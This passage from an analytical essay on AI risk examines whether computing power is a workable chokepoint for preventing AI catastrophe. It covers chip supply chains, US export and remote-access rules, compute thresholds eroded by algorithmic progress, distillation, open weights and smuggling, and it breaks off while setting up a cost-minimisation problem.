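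An ordinary crisis might have had few of these effects. Austria-Hungary considered attacking Serbia three times in 1912 and 1913 and decided against it each time. Lebow also examines the other powers, including Britain, France, Italy and Russia, and finds none that would have started a European war that summer without the assassination.

The case also depends on timing. German generals wanted to fight before 1917 because they expected Russia's improved railways and army to make their war plan unworkable by then. Lebow argues that they might then have had to adopt a defensive strategy, which would have removed a major reason to attack first. If so, a three-year delay might have prevented the war.

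A simple formula shows why both parts matter. If suitable triggers arrive at random, at an average rate of r per year, and the danger lasts t years, the chance of at least one is:

P = 1 − e^(−rt)

If one crisis a year is suitable on average, the chance of at least one suitable crisis in three dangerous years is 95 per cent. If only one crisis in ten has the necessary features, the chance falls to 26 per cent. The rarer of two necessary conditions is harder to replace, and Goertz and Levy point out that it is also the one people blame. When a smoker's house explodes, people blame the gas leak because the smoker lights matches all the time, but on an oil rig, where gas is common, they blame the cigarette.

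The formula assumes that nobody creates a trigger on purpose. Jack Levy argues that Germany's leaders would have created one because they saw their opportunity closing. In that case, r would have risen as t ran out. A possible reply, based on Lebow's chapter, is that the emperor and the chancellor found it so hard to accept responsibility for a great war that they needed a crisis that seemed to be somebody else's fault.

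William Thompson, another critic, doubts that a single case can settle the matter. He argues that if wars regularly break out under certain conditions, whatever incident precedes them, the incident can't be very important. Testing this requires many cases, including some where the conditions were present and no war followed. Paul Schroeder accepts that chance played a large part in the events of 1914 but considers the war unavoidable, because the steps needed to keep the peace had become unthinkable to the governments involved. He compares the situation to driving an old car with faulty brakes down a steep mountain road, where getting safely round one bend doesn't make the car safe for the next.

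In AI risk analysis, anyone who claims that another trigger or developer would have had the same effect should specify what a substitute would need, how many candidates meet those requirements, and whether anyone would deliberately supply a replacement. Past cases where a candidate appeared and the effect did not follow are evidence against the claim, but only if the underlying conditions were similar.

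### When an imperfect block is still worth having

A block may still be worthwhile when substitutes remain, if those substitutes are slower, more expensive, easier to detect or available to fewer actors. The table starts from the version of the example where groups adapt to losing C and changes one assumption at a time.

| Substitutes | Assumption | Cut in risk from blocking C |
|---|---|---|
| No special drawback | E rises to 0.35 and W to 0.45 at once | 11% |
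| Slower | The same rise takes effect after five of the ten years | About 25% |
| Dearer | E and W rise only half as far | 24% |
| Easier to detect | D, the chance that nobody stops the harm in time, falls from 0.5 to 0.4 | 29% |
| Open to fewer actors | Nearly all the groups that gain a route already had another | 37.5% |

The row for slower substitutes assumes that the risk is spread evenly over the decade. The block's benefit also depends on who adapts. In the last row, E and W rise as much as in the first row, but almost no additional groups become dangerous, so the block keeps nearly all of its original benefit. This might happen if only well-funded states could develop efficient methods and those states could already steal models. Blocking C would then do little to stop them but would still stop most other groups.

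These advantages can also occur together. A substitute that takes a large team years of work is also likely to be expensive and hard to hide. Saying that a control "can be evaded" is therefore not very informative without explaining who could evade it, how long that would take, what it would cost, and whether anyone would notice.

The answers to the same questions can also be reasons against a block. Large chip purchases may be fairly visible, while stolen software fits on a hard drive. If losing C pushed groups towards methods that were harder to detect, and D rose from 0.5 to 0.6, the risk would be about 0.154, which is higher than with no block. A government in that position might do better to let the groups buy chips and closely monitor how they use them.

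## Why computing power is the leading candidate

Computing power is the leading candidate for a chokepoint mainly because it seems possible to control in practice. Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that four properties make computing power easier to govern than the other inputs to AI: outsiders can detect it, its owners can keep others from using it, inspectors can measure it, and only a few companies supply it. None of these properties is evidence that a catastrophe requires computing power, so that claim needs separate support.

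### How computing power compares with data, algorithms and people

Sastry and colleagues rate each input on the four properties, and also rate the trained model that comes out at the end.

| Property | Computing power | Data | Algorithms | Skilled people | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
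| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Computing power is detectable because AI developers need so much of it in one place, whereas an algorithm or a dataset can be hidden on a hard drive. A cluster of 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting the cooling, and the largest data centres cover several football fields. But finding a data centre doesn't reveal what its owner uses it for, and most large ones contain mainly general-purpose hardware. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites software classifiers that distinguished AI training from other work with 95 per cent accuracy, but adds that nobody has systematically tested them against operators who disguise what they are doing.

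Computing power is excludable because a chip that is busy with one person's work can't do another's at the same time. Whoever has the chip can refuse access, and a cloud company can cut off a customer. Data and algorithms are different because anyone with a copy can share it without losing it. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Governments have some influence over where skilled people work, for example through visas, but civil liberties rightly limit it.

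Chips are also easy to count, and each has a known speed. Comparing researchers is much harder. Citation counts, for example, vary between fields and favour older scientists.

These ratings are judgements, and several of the nineteen co-authors worked at OpenAI. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the same work by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, calls suspicion on that account healthy. Still, the ranking is hard to dispute, since chips are easier to count than ideas. The more important limitation is that the ratings cover only how easily something can be controlled, not whether controlling it would reduce AI risk. Large passenger jets would also score high on all four properties, but grounding them would not prevent an AI catastrophe.

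### Six conditions for a supply of chips

A developer can use advanced AI chips only if six conditions all hold:

usable chips = design AND lithography AND fabrication AND memory AND packaging AND power

The table gives approximate numbers of suppliers in 2026 for the most advanced chips.

| Condition | What it contributes | Capable suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | The plan of the circuits | At least four, including Nvidia, AMD, Google and Huawei |
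| Lithography machines | Extreme ultraviolet light that prints the finest circuits on silicon | One: ASML |
| Fabrication | The factories that turn silicon into chips | Three: TSMC, Samsung and Intel |
| High-bandwidth memory | Stacked memory that feeds data to the processor quickly | Three main ones: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron |
| Advanced packaging | The joining of processor and memory in one unit | A handful, led by TSMC |
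| Power | Electricity for the data centre | Many |

Counting suppliers understates the concentration, because one company often has most of the market. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of data-centre graphics chips at over 90 per cent, and TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Their figures date from 2024 or earlier, but the market had not changed much by December 2026. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reported that month that only a few companies could make such chips and that the memory for them was in short supply.

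Blocking any one of these conditions is enough, but a planner has to stop every supplier that can meet it. That means at least four companies for design and three for fabrication, but only one for lithography, so {ASML} is a blocking set with a single member on this map.

Control over sales of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines is a weaker chokepoint than it looks, for two reasons. Stopping new sales does not affect the machines chipmakers already own or the chips already running in data centres. Extreme ultraviolet light may also not be strictly necessary. Sastry and colleagues note an argument that other techniques could produce high-end chips, though much less efficiently, and China has already made fairly advanced chips for Huawei's phones. Elly Rostoum of the Center for European Policy Analysis cites a US official's estimate that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced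 AI chips in 2025. Huawei was aiming to make 600,000 of its top model in 2026.

Rostoum also describes production as bottlenecked at every stage, from factories and packaging to memory and grid connections. A bottleneck in this sense is a shortage, which is different from a chokepoint. American data centres can wait years for a grid connection, which slows everyone who wants to build there. But electricity has so many suppliers that nobody could use it to stop a determined developer in another country.

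The few companies that dominate chip production are based in different countries, so no single government controls them all. ASML is Dutch, TSMC is Taiwanese, and two of the three main memory makers are South Korean. The United States partly gets around this by claiming jurisdiction over foreign products made with American technology, but it still needs other governments to cooperate.

### What computing power is necessary for

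The case that computing power is necessary is strongest for training a leading general-purpose model. According to Sastry and colleagues, the computation used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months and grew by a factor of 350 million in 13 years. The computation available per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years, or by a factor of 40 to 90 over the same period. Most of the growth must therefore have come from developers paying for more chips, which they are unlikely to have done unless the extra computation helped.

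That is good evidence that computing power contributes to capability. As with Mackie's litmus paper, it is weaker evidence that nothing else could substitute for it. Researchers have also found scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves as its developers use more computation, data and parameters. But a scaling law holds for a given architecture and algorithm, so it predicts what a developer could achieve with less computation and the same methods, not what better methods could achieve.

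*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls computing power the dominant factor in AI performance. This is plausible for general-purpose models, but there are exceptions among specialised ones. Training AlphaFold 2 to predict protein shapes better than any human took fewer than 10²³ operations, about a hundredth of the figure Heim and colleagues give for models like GPT-4. If a catastrophe needed only a dangerous specialised model trained with that much computing power, a limit on very large training runs wouldn't prevent it.

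Adapting an existing model usually takes far less computation than training it. Sastry and colleagues note that changes that take little computation after training can alter a model's behaviour considerably and make it less safe. A group that already has a capable model might therefore remove its safeguards without owning many chips.

A single copy of a model may need only a few dozen chips to run, but popular services need so many copies that most AI computation is used to run models rather than train them. If one copy needs 25 chips, a 20,000-chip cluster can run 800 copies. The chips need not belong to one owner, because once a developer publishes a model, thousands of people can each run it on their own hardware.

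| Activity | Computing power needed | Catastrophes that might require it |
|---|---|---|
| Training a leading general-purpose model | Tens of thousands of chips | Those that depend on an ability no existing model has |
| Adapting an existing model | Much less | Few, if any, require a large amount |
| Running one copy | Perhaps a few dozen chips | Few, if any, require a large amount |
| Running very many copies | A large total, possibly spread among many owners | Those that depend on AI throughout the economy |

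Different kinds of catastrophe therefore have different requirements. One copy of a model might be enough to help a terrorist design a pathogen, but a society would need a great many copies to depend on AI for most of its work. A takeover might need both a new ability and many copies, or neither if existing models turned out to be capable enough.

Once others can steal or download a model, they can use it without the computing power needed to train it. A limit on training can therefore be a chokepoint only for abilities that no available model has yet.

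### Whom the controls bind

Compute controls differ in whom they apply to, and many of them aren't meant to keep anyone from getting chips.

| Type of control | Whom it binds | Effect on access to many chips |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Buyers in, or companies from, certain countries | Reduces it for them and leaves everyone else's alone |
| Legal thresholds | Developers covered by the law | None, but large training runs trigger safety duties |
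| International caps (proposed) | Every country that joins | Would limit it for all of them |

**Export controls.** The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The rules in force in late 2026 come from the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Department of Commerce. Since 15 January, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials have considered exports to China of Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips case by case. Previously they presumed that they would refuse. The exporter has to show, among other things, that:

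- American customers won't have to wait longer for their own orders
- shipments of the product to China and Macau won't exceed half of those to American customers
- an independent laboratory in the United States will check the chips' specifications
- the buyer will screen its customers and prevent unauthorised remote use

Officials still presume that they will refuse anything more powerful, including Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

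Companies can rent chips as well as buy them. As the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had held since 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud fell outside its export rules. Data centres abroad could therefore rent chips to companies that couldn't have bought them. In a fault tree, buying and renting are inputs to the same OR gate, and the controls covered only buying.

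The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, covers the renting of computing power. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of the chips' combined speed. About 570 chips just below January's limit of 21,000 units each would reach that threshold, compared with the 20,000 chips in the cluster described above. Linked data centres count as one, so a customer can't avoid the rule just by splitting its work between them.

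Data centres that already provide this much computing power to such companies have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops. It also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the agency sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American-owned companies that meet reporting requirements are exempt from this requirement. The rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that the government never enforced.

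Congress may go further. In July 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported on a move to add three export-control measures to the annual defence bill. The measures were still pending on 4 December. One would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

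Even perfect export controls would not fully block access to large numbers of chips (C in the five-event example), because American companies would still have that access and might cause the catastrophe themselves. But the American rules are meant to serve national security and technological leadership, so it would be unfair to judge them only as a defence against every kind of AI catastrophe.

**Legal thresholds.** The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties on large developers from 1 January 2027.

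A developer that crosses one of these thresholds is still allowed to continue training. The laws use computing power to decide which models deserve attention, so in the five-event example they target the safeguards (S), not C. This approach assumes only that computing power is a reasonable indicator of danger, which is a much weaker claim than that it is necessary for danger.

A fixed threshold for computing power may be a poor indicator after a few years. If the computation behind leading models doubles every six months, it grows tenfold in about 20 months, so a threshold that once covered only the leading models soon covers models well behind them. Ansari also points out that the European law and the American reporting order of 2023, since revoked, both relied on developers' own figures and had no independent technical means of checking them.

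In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), Belfield proposes an international Secure Chips Agreement. Only countries that committed to safe and secure practices and passed inspection could buy large numbers of advanced chips. This would give countries a reason to join, but it would control who has the chips more than how many there are.

A cap that applied to everyone would come closer to blocking C. Ansari describes a proposal by Ramiah and colleagues for a "Global Compute Pause Button", under which tamper-proof chips would stop working after a set amount of computation. Some international proposals would also limit research.

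Nobody can yet enforce such a cap through the chips themselves. Nvidia's H100 counts its own operations, but the counters were designed to find faults, and an owner might be able to tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take between 18 months and four years to develop and another four years to become widespread enough. Until then, a treaty would have to rely on cruder checks, such as inspections, chip registries and measurements of electricity use.

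### The comparison with fissile material

People who want to control chips often point to nuclear weapons. A nuclear explosion requires a fast chain reaction, in which atoms split and release particles that split more atoms. To sustain one, a bomb needs several kilograms of material whose atoms split easily, in practice highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Both are hard to make. Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is the kind that splits easily, and separating it takes a large industrial plant. Plutonium has to be made in a reactor and then extracted at a chemical plant.

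"Fissile material", like "a blocked drain", is therefore a broad description, and it covers two substitutes. It still works as a target because there are only two and inspectors can watch for both. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, members may not export nuclear material or processing equipment to countries without nuclear weapons unless the material is under international safeguards.

Controls on nuclear material have had mixed results. India made its first nuclear device, tested in 1974, with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. But only nine countries now have nuclear weapons or are widely believed to, whereas President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s, and no terrorist group is known to have built one. The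 controls explain only part of this, since alliances also gave many countries a reason to do without the bomb. Still, the controls seem to have made the bomb slower and more expensive to get, and to have kept it from anyone without the resources of a state.

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes treating advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Both are physical goods that take great skill and expensive equipment to produce, and both are easier to contain than the knowledge of how to use them. Chips look easier to control in one respect, because more than a dozen countries have enriched uranium but only one company makes the most advanced lithography machines. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports Baker's argument that checking compliance could be about as manageable for AI as it has been for nuclear weapons. This would require inspectors to concentrate on things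 they can verify, such as chips, and governments to prepare the methods in advance.

The comparison is weaker on necessity. Physics sets a minimum amount of material for a bomb, but nobody knows of a minimum amount of computation for a dangerous AI. Better algorithms are likely to reduce whatever amount developers need today.

Peaceful and dangerous uses are also harder to separate for chips than for uranium. Most nuclear power stations run on uranium enriched to about 5 per cent or less, which can't make a bomb without further processing, so inspectors can permit one grade and forbid another. But a developer can use the same chips for a medical model and a dangerous one. Hidden chips are harder to find too, because they don't emit radiation.

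The greatest difference is that people can copy a trained model. Every bomb needs its own fissile material, so a country that steals a bomb design still has to find the uranium. A group that steals a trained model can skip training, the step that required so many chips.

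## How far substitutes weaken compute controls

A developer that can't get enough chips can use methods that need less computation, learn from a model that somebody else trained, download a finished model, or find chips that the controls don't reach. Developers already do all of these. How much these alternatives weaken a control depends partly on whom it binds, because some of them would disappear if the control prevented everyone from training large models.

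### How long a threshold lasts

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), asks whether governments could still restrain AI development if they later decided they had to. Barnett considers a treaty that would ban training runs above a set amount of computation and require monitoring of all large clusters of AI chips. The threshold works only while every dangerous model needs more computation than it allows, and better methods keep lowering that requirement. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

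Let M be the margin, meaning how many times more computation than the threshold a dangerous model needs today, and let r be the factor by which that requirement falls each year. The margin then lasts:

years = log M / log r

Suppose training a dangerous model takes 100 times the compute threshold. That margin lasts about 4.2 years if r is 3 and about 1.1 years if r is 60. After that, a developer could train the model without crossing the threshold.

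Each tenfold cut in the threshold would gain governments only 2.1 years if r is 3, and less than seven months if r is 60. Each cut would also bring smaller and more numerous clusters under monitoring. Barnett expects this to become infeasible at some point, for example if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train a dangerous model. A model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would need only one of them after a little over eight years at the slower rate, or a little over two at the faster one.

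### Why the estimates differ so much

The estimate of 3 comes from language models of 2012 to 2023 and covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The estimate of 60 comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which looks at models from 2023 to 2025 and includes the later stages of training. For each level of capability, it draws a line through the models that reached that level with less computation than any earlier model, and the slope gives the yearly improvement. A weighted average of the slopes gives 60, but the median is 16. The weights were chosen by judgement, and the paper's forecast for the coming year is about 20, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

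Because there are so few models to compare, a single pair can produce an absurd result. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with around a fifth of the training computation. If that rate continued for a year, the training computation needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* both warn against taking such figures seriously.

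The estimates also measure different things. MIRI's figure is for catching up to a level that someone else has already reached. A follower can benefit from better training data and the outputs of the leader's models, as well as better algorithms. Epoch AI suspects that better data account for most of the measured improvement.

At the other extreme, *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* uses the records of a public contest in which entrants train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight chips. The model's size and the data stay much the same, so nearly all the improvement must come from better methods. On this evidence, r is about 1.6, or about 2.2 after allowing for better data.

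Several estimates of r are close together, but their agreement may be less reassuring than it looks. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three between about 3 and 4, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6. According to the Epoch AI post, whose author worked on one of the best-known estimates, that estimate assumed every developer's methods were equally good at any given time. Without that assumption, the growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. The post's best guess for r is 10, with an 80 per cent chance that it is between 2 and 50.

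| r | Where the figure comes from | How long a hundredfold margin lasts | Time gained by cutting the threshold tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | Small models, with data held fixed | 9.8 years | 4.9 years |
| 3 | Low end of Barnett's range | 4.2 years | 2.1 years |
| 10 | Epoch AI's best guess | 2.0 years | 1.0 year |
| 20 | What MIRI's author expects | 1.5 years | 9 months |
| 60 | High end of Barnett's range | 1.1 years | 7 months |

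### Finding better methods with few chips

A cap on computing power would stay effective for longer if researchers needed a lot of computing power to find better methods. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested whether they do by studying 36 innovations used in pre-training two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each innovation, Barnett used the paper that introduced it to estimate how many operations the experiments took and how much hardware the researchers used.

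Even very strict caps would have allowed about half of the innovations, whether the limit was eight H100 chips or the total operations used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model that is tiny by today's standards. Nine of the 36 innovations took hardly any operations. Many of these were faster ways to do the same calculation, which people could check without training a whole model, though some needed a lot of hardware for a short test. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

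The study could underestimate or overestimate how much computing power innovations require. Published papers usually leave out failed experiments, and often the later work of confirming that an idea still helps in a large model. Companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind also keep innovations secret, which may have taken more computing power. But researchers who were short of chips would run smaller experiments and abandon poor ideas sooner.

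The number of operations used in the experiments also grew by a factor of about 2.5 each year, excluding innovations that needed almost none. If the trends continue, the median innovation of 2028 will use hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. A cap at that level might slow research then, although it is far above the eight chips that were enough for half of the earlier innovations.

Barnett's count also gives every innovation the same weight. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) separates compute-independent advances, which help at any scale, from compute-dependent ones, which help mainly in large training runs. Sanderson and colleagues tested some of each on small language models of two sizes. The compute-independent advances together made training up to 3.5 times as efficient. The compute-dependent ones made the smaller models worse and only matched the older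 methods as the models grew. The paper classes the transformer, the design behind today's leading language models, as compute-dependent. A developer under a compute cap would therefore keep many modest improvements but lose much of the benefit of the biggest ones.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared the transformer with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one. Extrapolating to the computation that notable models used in 2023, they estimate that methods had become about 3,360 times as efficient since 2012. The transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data account for 88 per cent of that gain on a logarithmic scale. For very small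 training runs, methods may have improved only about 20-fold, which is less than chips improved over a similar period.

Researchers could still have invented the transformer under the strict eight-chip cap, because the experiments behind it ran on a single machine with less than a tenth of the speed of one H100. But they couldn't have seen how well it works at scale. The second change corrected a mistake that earlier researchers had made partly because they had studied small models, so a cap might have left that mistake in place.

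The evidence for this dependence on scale is extrapolated from small experiments. Epoch AI points out that Gundlach and colleagues used at most about 10¹⁸ operations, while their conclusions extend to runs about 100,000 times larger. Epoch AI also notes that models improved during a year in which training computation grew little, which better data would explain more easily. Still, a developer working alone with little computing power probably improves at one of the slower rates in the table. The highest rates apply to developers who can learn from someone else's larger model.

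### Learning from somebody else's model

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the training computation. With the same reduction, a dangerous model that would otherwise need 100 times the threshold would need only three times the threshold. If r is 3, the margin would then last one year instead of 4.2. DistilBERT is a small and fairly old model, so the same reduction may not be possible for a dangerous one.

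The 3 per cent figure excludes the computation used to train the teacher. Somebody still had to do that larger training run, so distillation moves the need for computing power from one developer to another. A follower can use distillation to catch up with the leader, but distillation alone doesn't take anyone to a level of capability that no model has reached.

In September 2026, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on a very large scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens, the pieces of text that models process, from these models since at least late 2024, in breach of the terms of use. According to the agencies, distillation is the core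 of the companies' strategy and has made developing a leading model much faster and cheaper.

At least one detail of the accusation doesn't fit the models' release dates. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August. The agencies may have meant later versions of the Chinese models.

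The Chinese responses on record predate the September accusation. China's embassy in Washington denied similar charges earlier in the year and said that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights", according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) that Chinese officials had defended distillation in July as a standard technique. The American agencies also call distillation legitimate and useful in general, but they object to its scale and to how the companies got access.

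In December 2026 the best Chinese models were some months behind the strongest public American ones. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

It is hard to tell how much DeepSeek-V3 owed to better methods and how much to distillation. Its final training took about 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used about 30.8 million, on better chips, for a version of Llama 3 that performed no better. Sanderson and colleagues attribute much of this gap to DeepSeek's methods, though they mention doubts about the company's figures. The American agencies call its published training cost misleading because it omits the cost of data obtained by distillation. If better methods explain the result, other developers with few chips could repeat it without access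 to any American model. American companies could make it harder to repeat by protecting their models if it depended on distillation.

### Downloading a finished model

A group that downloads a trained model can skip training, and governments can't easily take the model back. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett estimates that the weights of the leading open models (the numbers a model learns in training) take up around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. If a released model turned out to be dangerous, a government would have to find every copy, and it might never be able to prove to other governments that it had. Barnett therefore considers such a release almost impossible to reverse.

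Controls would then have to cover running models as well as training them. Running one copy takes so few chips that inspectors would have to find and monitor very small clusters, which Barnett thinks could be prohibitively difficult. A developer with few chips could also use a model that can do AI research to look for more efficient methods, which would raise r in the formula for the life of a threshold.

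Open models therefore limit how long controls on training can keep an ability from spreading. If open models trail the leading models by eight months, anyone with a few chips can have the leading models' new abilities about eight months later, whatever the export rules are. The delay lasts longer only if open-model developers fall further behind or stop releasing their models.

### Smuggled and home-made chips

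On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang meant smuggling into China and maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export controls. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time he had acknowledged the smuggling.

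The admission confirms that smuggling happens, but not how much. A thousand smuggled chips would make up only a twentieth of a 20,000-chip training cluster. But if one copy of a model needs 25 chips, the same thousand could run 40 copies. Modest smuggling therefore undermines controls on using models long before it undermines controls on training them. It also creates a problem for any future treaty because, as Barnett notes, smuggled chips may not appear in the records inspectors would use to trace them.

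China also makes its own chips, but not nearly enough. The US estimate of Huawei's output in 2025 is at most 200,000 advanced chips, which CEPA describes as a fraction of Chinese demand. Huawei's target for 2026 is three times as high, but CEPA reports that demand for AI computing power has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If Chinese demand grew at that rate, a supplier that met 30 per cent of it one year and then tripled its output would meet only 18 per cent the next.

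Epoch AI estimates that TSMC made one to two million H100s in 2024. Huawei's production target for 2026 is well below that, and CEPA considers Huawei's chips materially worse than Nvidia's newer Blackwell systems for training leading models. These comparisons rest on an estimate by an official who enforces the controls and on a company's own target, so the true numbers could be higher or lower. But chip production can't grow quickly. Epoch AI estimates that a new cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five years to build, and Chinese chipmakers also lack the most advanced lithography machines.

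Developers may also become able to spread a large training run over many smaller sites, which would weaken monitoring designed to detect only big clusters. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) recommends countermeasures such as tracking chips and encouraging whistleblowers.

### The case that computing power still binds

Developers with few chips complain about the shortage. DeepSeek's chief executive, quoted by Sanderson and colleagues, said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". DeepSeek is often cited as proof that the controls don't work, so his complaint is good evidence that chips are hard to replace. A developer that could easily make up for a lack of chips with ingenuity would have little reason to mind the bans.

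Better methods also help the leaders. A developer with ten times as many chips can adopt the same improvement and stay ahead, and it gains more than its smaller rivals if the improvement is compute-dependent. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on computing power could substantially slow algorithmic progress, because researchers would struggle to discover the most valuable methods and to benefit from them. Epoch AI also expects slower growth in computing power to make new methods harder to find. It estimates that every tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year to the time between planning a project and releasing the model.

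The most important point in favour of compute controls is that most substitutes, such as distilling, stealing or downloading a model, depend on somebody having trained a large model first. So even if a particular group can avoid the need for large amounts of computing power, somebody in the world must still have used it.

The five-event example shows how much this could matter. Blocking one group's access to many chips (C) cut the risk by 39 per cent, because the group could still use efficient methods (E) or somebody else's model (W). Suppose instead that every country enforced a cap on large training runs before anyone had built a dangerous model. Both C and W would disappear, and only E would remain:

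P(T) = 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.04

The risk falls by 72 per cent. If the cap led developers to work harder on efficient methods and E rose from 0.2 to 0.35, the risk would still fall by 51 per cent. The example assumes that the cap works, so it leaves out hidden chips and countries that refuse to join.

This argument is much weaker if a suitable model already exists, because a cap on large training runs would then come too late. It also depends on E staying fairly small. If better data can replace most of the computation, or if AI systems find far more efficient methods, a developer could reach a dangerous level without a large training run anywhere in the chain.

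### What the controls can achieve

The present rules can't keep dangerous AI from being built somewhere in the world, because they leave American companies free to train models of any size. A worldwide cap could do so for a time, but any fixed threshold will eventually fail as long as r stays above 1. Barnett thinks governments that wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably have to restrict some research as well. Computing power is therefore at best a temporary chokepoint, and it would last longest if the cap began while dangerous models were still far out of reach.

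**Delaying particular actors.** Export controls do better here, though the delay may be short. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that computation for the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. If methods also become three times as efficient each year (r = 3), the leader's effective computation grows 15-fold a year. A rival with a tenth of the leader's chips, the same methods and the same rate of growth would reach the leader's present level in log 10 / log 15 = 0.85 years, or about ten months. If r were 20, it would take six months. These figures roughly match the actual gap between Chinese and American models, but that doesn't mean the controls caused it, since the Chinese companies might have been behind anyway.

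A rival that can't get enough chips may also fall further behind, because its computing power grows more slowly than the leader's. Even a rival that catches up in quality needs chips to run its models. Controls may therefore limit how widely a rival can use AI in its economy and armed forces even after it has a good model. This limit is useful to a government worried about military or economic competition, but much less useful to one worried that a small group will misuse a single copy of a model.

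A compute threshold can give governments time to prepare other measures, but whether it gives them enough depends on the measures. Ansari cites an estimate that secure chip-based monitoring would take about 5.5 to 8 years to develop and spread. If the threshold's margin shrinks by a factor of 3 each year (r = 3), it would need to start at about 420 to last 5.5 years, or about 6,600 to last eight. If r is 10, lasting even 5.5 years requires a margin of more than 300,000. But if r is 1.6, a margin of 100 would last almost ten years. Governments that can't tell which rate applies would be unwise to rely on a threshold for the whole period, and should give priority to measures that they can have ready within a year or so.

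## Building a set of measures when no single one suffices

A planner with no usable chokepoint has to combine measures, and each one costs something. In the five-event example, suppose preventing C (access to many chips) costs 3, E (efficient methods) costs 5, W (somebody else's model) costs 4, S (failure of the safeguards) costs 20 and D (failure to stop the harm in time) costs 8. These invented costs include any benefits that people lose.

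Finding the cheapest blocking set is a weighted hitting-set problem. Let x be 1 for an event that the planner prevents and 0 for one that they don't:

minimise 3x(C) + 5x(E) + 4x(W) + 20x(S) + 8x(D)

subject to:

- x(C) + x(S) + x(D) ≥ 1
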